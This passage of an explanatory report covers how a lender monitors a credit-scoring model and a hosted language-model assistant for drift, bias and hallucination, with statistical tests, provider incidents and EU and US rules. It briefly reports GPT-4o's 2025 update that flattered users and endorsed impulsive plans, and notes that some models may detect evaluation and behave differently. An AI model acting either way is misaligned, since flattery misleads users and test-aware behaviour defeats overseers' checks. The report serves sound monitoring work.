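The lender can't observe next year's repayments yet, but it can use an early substitute, such as a missed payment in the first three months. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical parallel, using readmission within 30 days as a substitute for a 90-day outcome. The paper warns that such substitutes may become less reliable over time, so the lender should keep comparing early missed payments with final defaults.

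If the model was right 90 per cent of the time at release, labelling about 70 randomly chosen cases is enough to detect a fall to 80 per cent. Detecting a fall to 87 per cent takes about 670. Both sample sizes give a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing the fall. The sample must be random because labelling only the doubtful cases, though it would find more errors, would exaggerate the error rate unless staff correct for how they chose the cases.

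Labels from a second model can make a small sample go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the true labels to correct the second model's mistakes. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

error rate = error rate by machine labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by machine labels) on the small sample

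Suppose the machine labels give an error rate of 8 per cent across 1,500 loans. On 100 loans with known outcomes, they give 9 per cent when the true rate is 12. The labels understate the rate by 3 percentage points on those 100 loans, so the corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 per cent.

In a test with increasingly noisy images, the monitored model's error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The method that combined true labels with machine labels raised an alarm at about step 760, a method that used only true labels did so at about step 800, and a method without labels raised no alarm. In this test, having some true labels therefore mattered much more than adding machine labels, which brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps. These tests allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, more than many lenders would accept.

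### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

If staff run a fresh test at the 5 per cent level every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 per cent. Sequential tests avoid this problem, so staff can check them after every new case.

Many sequential tests work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with $1 of imaginary money and stakes it on each new case, at odds that make the average gain zero if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches $c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks.

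Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use this approach to monitor models. When a new label arrives, their method measures how far the prediction was from the outcome and calculates p, roughly the share of reference cases with a larger error. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet that errors have grown multiplies the money by

1 − (p − 0.5)

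A case with a larger error than 90 per cent of the reference cases has a p of 0.1 and multiplies the money by 1.4. Fourteen such cases in a row would turn $1 into more than $100. An unusually accurate prediction, with a p of 0.9, multiplies the money by 0.6. The full method divides the money among several bets, including a bet that errors have become smaller.

WATCH also gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the current applicants, so it can adapt to mild changes in the inputs without raising an alarm. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, concept drift is the more likely explanation.

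When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1 per cent, WATCH detected concept drift in three datasets after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracked losses. The advantage was much smaller, and disappeared on one dataset, under another common guarantee that limits how often false alarms occur on average. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a missing condition, but this did not affect their experiments.

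While testing a rival method, Oda rebuilt WATCH rather than using the original software. The rebuilt version detected strong changes very quickly, often within about 50 cases, but it missed a subtler change in three of five data streams and raised false alarms in two of five streams that had no change. More generally, Dolin and colleagues are concerned that tests of this family assume the order of cases carries no information when nothing has changed, while hospital data are often correlated over time. Loan applications may have the same problem because of seasons and advertising campaigns.

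### Alarms for harmful change only

A monitor can also ignore any change that leaves accuracy within an agreed tolerance. Zhang and colleagues describe such a test, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. It raises an alarm only when

lower limit on the live error rate > upper limit on the reference error rate + tolerance

Suppose the model was wrong on 10 per cent of 5,000 reference cases. A standard formula gives an upper limit of 11.7 per cent for its true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the lender tolerates a rise of 3 percentage points, the alarm goes off only when the lender can be confident that the live error rate is above 14.7 per cent.

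The live error rate in this test is an average since release, which can hide a recent rise in errors. If the model ran for a year with 10 per cent errors and then jumped to 20 per cent, the average would not pass 13 per cent until the sixth month after the jump, even if the lender learned every outcome immediately. Restarting the test each quarter would help, but the lender would have to divide its allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

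Versions of this test that don't use labels rely on a second model to estimate errors, and it may do so poorly. The error estimators that Badea and colleagues trained for their X-ray models explained only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in errors.

Dolin and colleagues argue that tests with stated error rates should become standard for medical AI. They cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They think hospitals should test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. They also describe testing performance against a fixed minimum, which would stop tolerated declines from adding up each time the lender chose new reference data.

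### Setting thresholds by cost

With a lower alarm threshold, the lender detects drift sooner but gets more false alarms. It can estimate both effects by replaying old data, first unchanged and then with an artificial change, such as a higher default rate among salaried borrowers. Suppose a false alarm costs $4,000 to investigate, and harmful drift occurs once every two years and costs $30,000 for each month it continues.

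| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 6 | 1 |
| Average delay in detecting drift | 1 month | 3 months |
| Yearly cost of false alarms | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected yearly cost of delay | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Total | $39,000 | $49,000 |

The lower threshold is cheaper here, but the higher one would be cheaper if harmful drift occurred less than once every three years.

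These delays are for labels that arrive immediately. In Oda's experiments, published in September 2026, detecting concept drift took 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Late labels did not slow the detection of input changes, which needs no labels.

With 1,000 applications a month and a 12-month wait for labels, the same detector would need more than 13 months to detect concept drift in the lender's model. Using missed payments in the first three months as labels would cut this to just over four months. At $30,000 a month, detecting harmful drift nine months earlier would save $270,000 each time it occurs, far more than the lender could save by adjusting its threshold.

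## Detecting changes in a language model run by someone else

The lender keeps a copy of its scoring model, so it can check that nobody has altered it, but it has no copy of the hosted model behind its assistant. The provider can change that model while customers go on asking the same questions, so comparing this month's questions with last month's would not detect the change. The lender has to send the model the same prompts at intervals and compare the replies.

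### What a provider can change

Many providers offer pinned versions of their models. A pinned version is usually a model name with a date, and that name should always refer to the same model. Pinning helps with some changes more than others.

| Change | What happens | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | The provider trains the model further and serves the result under the same name | Usually |
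| Compression | The provider stores the model's numbers less precisely (quantisation) or removes some of them (pruning) to save money | Not necessarily |
| System prompt | The provider edits the hidden instructions that precede each conversation in its product | No |
| Default settings | The model does less reasoning before it answers, for example | Only if the customer chooses the settings itself |
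| Routing | Some requests go to a wrongly configured server or a smaller model | No |
| Serving fault | A bug in the surrounding software distorts the output | No |
| Retirement | The provider withdraws the model | No |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify that a pinned model version stays the same. It also describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

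A provider can retire a model quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. The lender therefore can't count on having the old model available for comparison, and should save that model's replies while it can.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known argument about a changing hosted model concerned the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions the same tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The mathematics test originally consisted of asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

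All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100 per cent by always saying yes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points this out and reports a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, which found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. It argues that GPT-4 had been guessing all along and only its usual guess had changed. It also criticises the coding test, which checked whether a reply would run exactly as written. The June version lost marks for adding text around its code, even when the code was correct.

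Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. The June version labelled 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite (misprinted as 99.7 in the paper), which supports the critics. But the March version scored well above the 50 per cent it would have got by labelling every number prime.

The choice of composites probably explains part of this disagreement. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed on the hard ones.

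GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning. When told to think step by step, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters and the June version about four, just enough for the answer. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and the June version's by 0.1. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, instead rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

A change in a model's default behaviour is easier to repair than a loss of ability, because a new prompt may restore the old behaviour. But as the critics acknowledged, the change can affect a business in the same way until someone finds that prompt.

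The lender could repeat the original mistake if it tested its assistant only on loans that carry an early repayment charge, because an assistant that always said "yes, there is a charge" would get a perfect score. Half of the test questions should concern loans without a charge, and staff should report accuracy for the two halves separately. They should also grade each reply's correctness and format separately.

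### Incidents that providers have described

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that results from standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout that week could have had answers from the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

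Anthropic's models became less reliable in August 2025 because of faults in how the company ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping bugs:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
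- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- **A compiler bug.** Software that translated the model's code for Google's chips sometimes caused the most probable next token to be dropped.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer's tests could easily have missed it too. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted at random, a daily test of 25 prompts would have had only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one misrouted request. In a test of 500 prompts, about four would have been misrouted, and accuracy would have fallen by less than 1 percentage point even if all four replies were wrong. The faults also affected customers unevenly, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests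 were likely to go there too.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three changes in the product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and added an instruction to keep replies short, and a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed that it lowered performance by 3 per cent.

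The interface businesses use to reach the model directly was not affected, so a business that sent test prompts there would have found nothing wrong. The lender should therefore test its assistant in the form customers use, as well as the underlying model. It should also count complaints, because in both of Anthropic's incidents users noticed a problem before the company's evaluations detected it.

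### Building a fixed prompt set

The lender needs to use the same prompts in every test. It can take most of them from its pre-release tests: questions about fees, questions without an answer, and paired requests that differ only in a customer's name. It should save copies of the documents each prompt needs and reuse them, because otherwise a new fee schedule could look like a change in the model.

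The monitoring prompts should be kept private, because a developer might train on published prompts and a provider could in principle recognise a known prompt and treat it differently. Staff should pin the model's version where possible, set the reasoning effort and other options themselves, and store every reply in full with its date.

Anyone monitoring a hosted model should also send each prompt several times. The model can answer identical requests differently even without the random choice of tokens, because other customers' requests and differences between machines slightly alter the calculations. When Sarkar repeatedly asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, the lists varied for 72 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt. Running the whole set twice on the first day shows how much the replies vary when nothing has changed.

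Staff should keep the prompts that the model gets wrong on the first day. If they kept only the prompts it got right, they would include some that it got right by chance. The model would get some of those wrong the next time, and accuracy would appear to fall even if the model had not changed.

### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

Suppose the assistant answers 450 of 500 prompts correctly in March and 430 in June, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. A standard test for two separate samples divides the difference by its standard error:

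z = 0.04 ÷ √(0.88 × 0.12 × 2/500) ≈ 1.95

Here 0.88 is the average accuracy. The result is just below the usual limit of 1.96, so the fall is borderline.

But the two samples contain the same prompts, and the lender knows what happened to each one.

| | Right in June | Wrong in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Wrong in March | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

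The 460 prompts with the same result both times say nothing about the direction of change. If the model had not changed, the other 40 should have split roughly evenly between improvements and declines. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

χ² = (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

The critical value for this statistic at the 5 per cent level is 3.84. An unchanged model would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 in only about two of every thousand tests, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

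Pairing helps because a prompt that is hard in March is usually hard in June. If the two results for each prompt were unrelated, about 63 answers would go from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The statistic would then be about 3.8, which is no clearer evidence of a change than the first test gave.

Staff should also report how many answers changed. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though 40 answers had changed. Chen and colleagues call the share of changed answers "mismatch". If staff run the set every day, they should use a sequential test to keep false alarms from accumulating.

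### Model Equality Testing

Accuracy can stay the same while a model's replies change in other ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs no correct answers:

1. Send a set of prompts to the reference model, several times each, and save the replies. The reference can be the same hosted model at an earlier date.
2. Send the same prompts to the current model equally often.
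3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure described earlier for loan applications, with these counts as the similarities.
5. Check the result against chance by shuffling the replies between the two sets, as before.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantisation and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. It was much worse at distinguishing a full-precision model from one using 16-bit numbers, a mild and common form of compression. It could also detect further training on computer code, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

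In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models. They flagged 11 as different from the published models, even after allowing for 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Replies can differ without being worse. On programming tasks, the size of the difference in replies explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much accuracy differed. Passing the test also does not prove that a service is faithful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resellers that claim to provide well-known models, notes that the test covers only the sampled prompts.

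### Cheaper tests

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by using token probabilities. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. They do this repeatedly on two dates, average each token's log probabilities for each date, and measure how far the averages have moved. They again use a shuffling test to check whether chance could explain the result.

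On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, this method detected the changes with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. The method could detect a single step of further training. But it needs token probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

They then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

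A later method needs only the text of the reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the least random setting, a model gives most prompts the same first token every time, but for a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

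To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. Suppose one of these prompts produces "A" and "B" equally often. If the lender later sends it ten times, the chance that an unchanged model gives the same letter every time is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and found border inputs easily for most.

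| Test | What it needs | Cost of hourly use | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Correct answers | $332 a year | Accuracy has changed |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of many replies | $146 a year | Replies have changed |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | $0.14 a year | Something in the model or its machinery has changed |
| Border inputs | One token of text at temperature zero | About a thirtieth of comparable text-only methods | The same |

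The dollar figures assume the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The cheap tests can't distinguish a harmful update from a harmless change of hardware, and they may miss changes that appear only later in a reply, such as a change in its length. The lender could run one of these tests every hour and send its 500 prompts whenever the test raises an alarm. It should also send the prompts on a regular schedule, because the cheap test may miss a fault that affects few requests.

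### When the grader changes

A language model that grades the replies can drift too. This happened in Naboulsi's study of fake citations, where a model with web search judged 31,980 citations. The table shows them in the order the model judged them.

| | First 16,500 | Next 7,500 | Last 7,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with no recorded checking | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Judged real | 46.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
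| Judged fabricated | 36.9% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Judged unverifiable | 16.7% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The kinds of citation hardly differed between the three periods, so the judge must have changed. Its searching recovered in the last period, but the share of citations it labelled fabricated did not return to the earlier level. Monitoring only how much it searched would therefore have wrongly suggested that the problem was over. Naboulsi could not establish the cause.

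In an early check, the judging procedure agreed with human labels on 96 per cent of 50 citations, but 88 per cent of those citations were real, so a judge that called everything real would have done almost as well. Naboulsi therefore labelled 150 more, including many more fabrications, without seeing the procedure's verdicts. After weighting, the procedure was right on 72 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "real". Only the procedure was right on 57 citations, and only the "real" rule was right on 21, a clear difference by McNemar's test. One person did all the labelling, so the labels may contain errors.

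A judge that is equally harsh on every group usually makes the differences between them look smaller, but one that becomes harsher on only some groups can create a false difference. Naboulsi found no sign that the drift had affected models differently depending on their stage of training. Across the different instructions the models had received, one test found no significant unevenness over time, but another, based on how much the judge had checked, found some.

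In the most direct test, the judge reassessed 500 of the same citations using identical prompts. Of the 250 from the first period, 29 changed from unverifiable to fabricated and three changed the other way, while only four changed between real and fabricated. Most of the changes therefore came from how the judge handled doubtful cases.

The lender can use the same method at every test by saving 300 of the assistant's replies, labelled by its staff, and having the grader mark them again each time. If the share of new replies marked false rises from 7 to 12 per cent, and the share of saved replies marked false rises just as much, the grader has probably changed rather than the assistant. Pinning the grader's version makes changes in the grader less likely but can't rule them out if it searches the web, because search results and access to websites also change.

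## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding to it

When a monitor raises an alarm, staff need to find the cause before they choose a remedy. Retraining the scoring model won't help if the application form has started sending monthly instead of annual income, and updating the fee schedule won't help if the provider has changed the assistant's model. If customers may be being harmed, the lender should limit the damage first, for example by sending the affected cases to staff.

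### A diagnostic order

The checks below run roughly from the fastest to the slowest. Each one also rules out an explanation that could distort the next.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What a result points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the pipeline and the model version | It takes minutes, and a fault here would distort every later comparison | Missing or wrongly converted inputs, or a new model, cutoff or grader, point to a technical change |
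| 2. Rerun the frozen test set | The cases are the same as before, so a change in customers can't explain a difference | Different outputs mean that the model, its settings or its documents have changed |
| 3. Compare periods | It needs only recent cases | A new mix of cases, with the same results for each kind, points to covariate shift |
| 4. Compare groups within segments | It needs more cases, and data on group membership | A wider gap between similar applicants points to proxy bias |
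| 5. Label a fresh sample | It costs the most, and the earlier steps show where to sample | More errors on familiar kinds of case point to concept drift, and false statements to hallucination |

A frozen test set is a collection of saved inputs with their recorded outputs. The scoring model should give every saved application the same score as before. For the assistant, staff should run the set twice. The first run uses the documents saved with the questions, and staff grade the answers against the fees in force when those documents were saved. The second run uses the live documents, and staff grade the answers against today's fees.

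| Accuracy with saved documents | Accuracy with live documents | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | Customers are asking different questions |
| As before | Lower | Documents are outdated or missing, or the search is faulty |
| Lower | Lower | The model, its instructions or the grader has changed |

A good result on the frozen set doesn't rule out a fault in either system. The loan outcomes in that set are old, so if salaried borrowers have begun to default more often, the scoring model will still be right about last year's loans. Rao and colleagues also note that some language models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in normal use.

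In the third step, staff divide the cases into segments, such as salaried and self-employed applicants, and split the change in the overall rate into two parts:

change = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate + sum of new share × (new rate − old rate)

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of cases, and the second is the effect of different results within segments. The formula works for approvals, errors and false answers. Staff apply it to each group separately in the fourth step. If approvals of self-employed applicants fell equally in both groups, a new cutoff is more likely to be the cause than a problem specific to group B.

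The fresh sample should come mainly from the segments where the earlier steps found a change, with some random cases from elsewhere to catch anything those steps missed. When staff find a false answer, rewording the question will help show whether the assistant needs better instructions or more information.

When staff find a fault, they should estimate how much of the alarm it explains and keep looking for other causes while a large part remains unexplained. Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025 overlapped, so fixing one would not have ended the complaints.

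### A bias alarm caused by a change in applicants

Suppose the lender approves 70 per cent of salaried applicants and 30 per cent of self-employed ones in both groups. Then group B's mix of applicants changes.

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both periods | 65% | 35% | 56% |
| Group B, before | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B, after | 35% | 65% | 44% |

The selection-rate ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.79, just below the four-fifths guideline, and the monitor raises an alarm. Staff first need to check whether the fall is real. Reliably detecting a 6-point fall in group B's selection rate requires about 1,080 group B applicants in each period, or nearly four months of applications per period if 300 arrive a month.

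If the fall is real, the formula accounts for all of it:

(0.35 − 0.50) × 70% + (0.65 − 0.50) × 30% = −10.5 + 4.5 = −6 points

The second sum is zero because approval rates within each segment have not changed. The model also gives every application in the frozen set the same score as before, so the model is unchanged. The cause is the larger share of self-employed people among group B's applicants. A large employer may have cut jobs in the districts where group B lives, or the lender's advertising may have reached different people.

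That establishes the cause, but the calculation does not test whether the 30 per cent approval rate for self-employed applicants is justified. If many of the self-employed applicants the lender refuses would have repaid, the rule was always too strict, and it now affects more of group B.

The choice of segments can also hide a proxy. Under the earlier postcode rule, both groups had identical approval rates within each postcode, so this method would attribute the entire 60-point gap to where people live. That calculation would be correct, but postcode was itself the suspected proxy. Staff should therefore also test whether self-employment is a proxy, estimate how many reliable borrowers the lender refuses in each group, and look for a less unequal rule.

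The opposite change would raise no alarm. Suppose the salaried share of group B's applicants had risen to 65 per cent, while the group's approval rates had fallen to 64 per cent for salaried applicants and 24 per cent for self-employed ones. Its overall approval rate would still be 50 per cent, although the lender had become harsher on group B in both segments.

### How one failure produces another

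Drift can cause hallucination. If the lender raises its early repayment charge and nobody updates the documents, the assistant will confidently give the old figure. Repeating the question or checking the answer against the same old document will not reveal the error. Supplying documents is normally a remedy for hallucination, but outdated documents can cause it, as in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, where GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answer in 89 per cent of the medical cases.

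Drift can also widen gaps between groups, because a change in the population rarely affects everyone equally. In Ji and colleagues' study, older models performed significantly worse than new ones for at least one subgroup in 93 per cent of tasks, but for patients as a whole in only 9.7 per cent. The patients in a subgroup did not necessarily share a race or sex, but a lender that monitors only its model's overall accuracy could still miss a decline confined to one protected group.

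The rate of false statements can differ between groups of users. A model may answer a question correctly in English but not in Hindi, for example. Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's replies in English are false, compared with 8 per cent in Spanish. If 10 per cent of customers write in Spanish and the rest in English, 2.6 per cent of all replies are false. If 40 per cent write in Spanish, 4.4 per cent are false. An engineer might suspect that the provider changed the model, when the cause is the growing share of Spanish-speaking customers combined with a difference in error rates that was there from the start.

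### Comparing the responses

A remedy for one failure can make another worse.

| Response | Best suited to | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A bad update | The old version's false answers and group gaps return, and its knowledge is older |
| Recalibration | Risk estimates that are too high or too low overall | More refusals near the cutoff, perhaps mostly in one group |
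| Retraining | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes | A wider group gap, or new errors where the old model did well |
| Refreshed sources | False answers from outdated documents | Unequal service if some languages get the update later |
| More abstention | Frequent confident errors | Fewer useful answers, especially for customers whose wording the model handles badly |
| Changed inputs or cutoffs | A gap that comes from a proxy | Lower accuracy, more weight on another proxy, and different borrowers in the next dataset |
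| Human review | Rare but costly errors | Reviewers' own biases, and interventions that alter the outcomes used to check for drift |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm without a quick fix | A return to an older process that may be less accurate or less fair |

Recalibrating a scoring model can widen the gap in approval rates between groups, even though it corrects the probabilities without changing the order of applicants. Suppose the overall default rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent through label shift. An applicant whose risk the model used to put at 5 per cent now has a risk of 10 per cent, which is the lender's cutoff. With correct estimates, the lender therefore refuses everyone whose old estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent. If that range contains 10 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, and their approval rates were 80 and 70 per cent, the rates fall to 70 and 45 per cent. The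 ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's drops from 0.88 to 0.64. Keeping the old estimates would not solve the problem, because the lender would misjudge its risk, but it should know about the wider gap before recalibrating.

Retraining can restore accuracy while widening the gap in approval rates between groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with two postcodes, suppose 55 per cent of those in X and 52 per cent of those in Y would repay. A model that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay accepts all the applicants and is right 53.5 per cent of the time. If repayment in Y then falls to 45 per cent, the model's accuracy drops to 50 per cent. A retrained model refuses everyone in Y, which raises accuracy to 55 per cent. However, approval rates fall from 100 per cent in both groups to 80 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The lender also stops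 collecting repayment outcomes from Y.

Real models don't always change so sharply, but retrained versions that are equally accurate can still differ in how much they amplify bias. Staff should therefore compare the gaps between groups in several versions before choosing one.

Retraining may also not help. In Ji and colleagues' study, the old model's score had fallen on some predictions, and a new model was not significantly better on almost half of them. Newer training data also made little difference in the fraud study. If cases have become harder to predict, newer examples of the same inputs may add little. The lender might do better to collect a more informative input, such as the bank-statement check.

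Abstaining more often can also withhold many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues found that their probe blocked about half of them. If the assistant is less confident about questions in Spanish, it will also refuse Spanish speakers more often when a single confidence threshold applies to everyone. Lowering the threshold for Spanish speakers would give them more answers, but also more false ones.

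Human reviewers who see one loan application at a time can't see a gap between groups, and may widen it. Withdrawing a system also removes whatever it did well. When the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert, it stopped any correct warnings along with the false ones.

Before replacing a model, staff can run the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect customers, and repeat on both the checks for false answers, gaps between groups and drift. Making one change at a time lets them see the effect of each. They should keep the old version in case they need to go back to it.

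### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places the main monitoring duty on a system's provider, and separate duties on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. A European lender that built its own scoring model is both. The European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The article sets no test, threshold or frequency, so the lender has to choose and justify its own. Financial institutions may add these elements to the monitoring they already do under financial-services law, if the result protects people equally well.

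The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the EU AI Act defines it, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Financial institutions meet the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial-services law, and they keep the logs with their other financial records.

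A deployer must also report serious incidents immediately. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a scoring model could qualify, but a wrong answer from the assistant about a fee usually would not. The assistant is probably not a high-risk system in any case.

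Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers in the same chapter, including Article 26. These provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law dropped a proposal to link the delay to the Commission's view of whether everyone was ready.

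It is less clear when Article 72 applies, because it is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus does not list as postponed. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left it unchanged except where a provision has its own date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that monitoring and incident reporting already apply to AI in certain regulated products. This matches the text of the law, but Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that are not yet in force, and the rules meant to identify which systems it covers are also postponed. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before the later dates.

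Official guidance on monitoring plans may also come late. *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, three months before the duties for credit scoring begin.

A scoring model in use before December 2027 falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, so changing it in response to drift could bring it under those rules. For systems that have already been through the Act's initial assessment, the related term "substantial modification" excludes changes the provider planned for in that assessment. Routine recalibration is less likely to count as a significant change than a new prediction target, but the lender should take legal advice before relying on that difference.

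### American guidance for banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes two checks that a bank would use to detect drift. Ongoing monitoring assesses whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If results move outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough authority to get a model changed.

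The guidance isn't binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could monitor its profits closely under it without comparing approval rates between groups.

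The guidance covers the lender's scoring model but not its assistant, because it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence). Under it, banks should rely on their general risk management for such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The three agencies said they would issue a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

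Examiners have since received more specific material. The OCC (2026) published a framework to help them evaluate banks' use of advanced AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in areas including credit decisions and customer service. The framework covers performance monitoring, testing and vendor risks, among other topics. In September 2026, an umbrella group of state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, so many smaller banks that are not the main audience for the federal guidance may face these questions.

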